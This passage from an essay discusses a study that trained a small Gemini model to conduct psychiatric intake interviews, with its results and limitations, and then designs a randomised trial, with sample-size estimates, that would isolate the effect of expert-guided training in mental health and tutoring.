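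Google DeepMind has come closest to the right comparison, in psychiatry. For *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small current model, to conduct a psychiatrist's first interview with a patient. The copy practised on simulated patients, and another language model scored it against a clinical rubric to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers then gave the original model and the trained copy the same detailed clinical prompt.

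Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios. The same psychiatrist played each scenario once with each version of the model, without knowing which version they were talking to. The psychiatrists revealed some important facts only if the model built enough trust or asked the right question, so the model had to obtain that context itself. Another 15 psychiatrists rated the transcripts.

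| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Good communication practices followed | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |

The trained model scored higher overall in 46 of the 60 pairs. No psychiatrist conducted the same interviews, so the study has no direct human standard. Measured against a "favorable" rating of 4 instead, training closed about 43% of the gap in clinical skill. Even the trained model recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of the interviews.

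Since the model and prompt were the same, training must have caused the improvement, but it's less clear what the model learned. The trained version took a median of 60 turns per interview, while the original took eight. An interviewer who asks more questions will usually find out more, so a prompt telling the original model to keep going might have produced part of the gain. The difference in length may also have weakened the blinding, because a psychiatrist who met both versions could easily tell them apart, even without knowing which one was trained.

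Sixty turns might also be too many for a real patient, who could be tired or frightened and give up halfway. The psychiatrists had agreed to play patients. They also knew which facts mattered to a diagnosis, unlike the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' study. Schmidgall and colleagues used psychiatrists partly to avoid exposing patients to an untested system, so their results cover the quality of the interviews but not whether anyone got better.

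### A trial that would isolate expert training

A trial that isolates expert-guided training would use one model throughout and randomly assign real users to different versions of it. Two groups are enough to measure the effect of training, but four would also separate it from prompting and from the effects of extra training in general:

| Group | Additional training | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | A short description of the task |
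| Prompted | None | The best prompt experts can write |
| Generic training | The same amount, using data without expert judgments | The experts' prompt |
| Expert training | Examples, ratings or rubrics from experts | The experts' prompt |

Comparing the expert-training group with the prompted group shows what training adds beyond everything experts can write down. Comparing it with the generic-training group shows how much of that gain comes from the experts. A fifth group, helped by human professionals, would provide the benchmark for calculating what share of the gap was closed.

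Users and assessors should not know which version is in use, and the developer should keep every version unchanged until the trial ends. Human supervisors should follow the same rules in every group. If they correct the untrained model more often, their work could hide the benefit of training, so the researchers should count those corrections as an outcome too. The main outcome should matter after the conversation, such as symptoms two months later or an exam taken without help.

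Such a trial would have to be large, because two versions of a good chatbot probably differ less than a chatbot and a waiting list do. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the approximate number of people needed is:

people per group = 15.7 / d²

A trial needs about 98 people per group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is similar to the pooled effect of therapy chatbots on depression. If expert training adds only 0.1, the trial needs 1,570 per group, before allowing for dropouts. Kuta and colleagues lost more than a third of their participants by the final survey.

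Giving some people in distress a model without the expert-guided training would be justified only while nobody knew whether that training helped. Many people already take their problems to general chatbots, so the group using the prompted model would receive something similar, with closer supervision. Researchers could start with people at low risk and stop early if one version proved harmful.

A school trial would be easier because Eedi's platform already chooses a tutor at random for each session, so it could add ordinary Gemini with LearnLM's prompt as another option. Detecting a difference as large as the 5.5 points between LearnLM and human tutors would take roughly 1,200 sessions with each model, and somewhat more because the same pupils return. To measure transfer, the researchers could also have both models help with history essays, where a model can't use an answer key to identify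 what the pupil has misunderstood.
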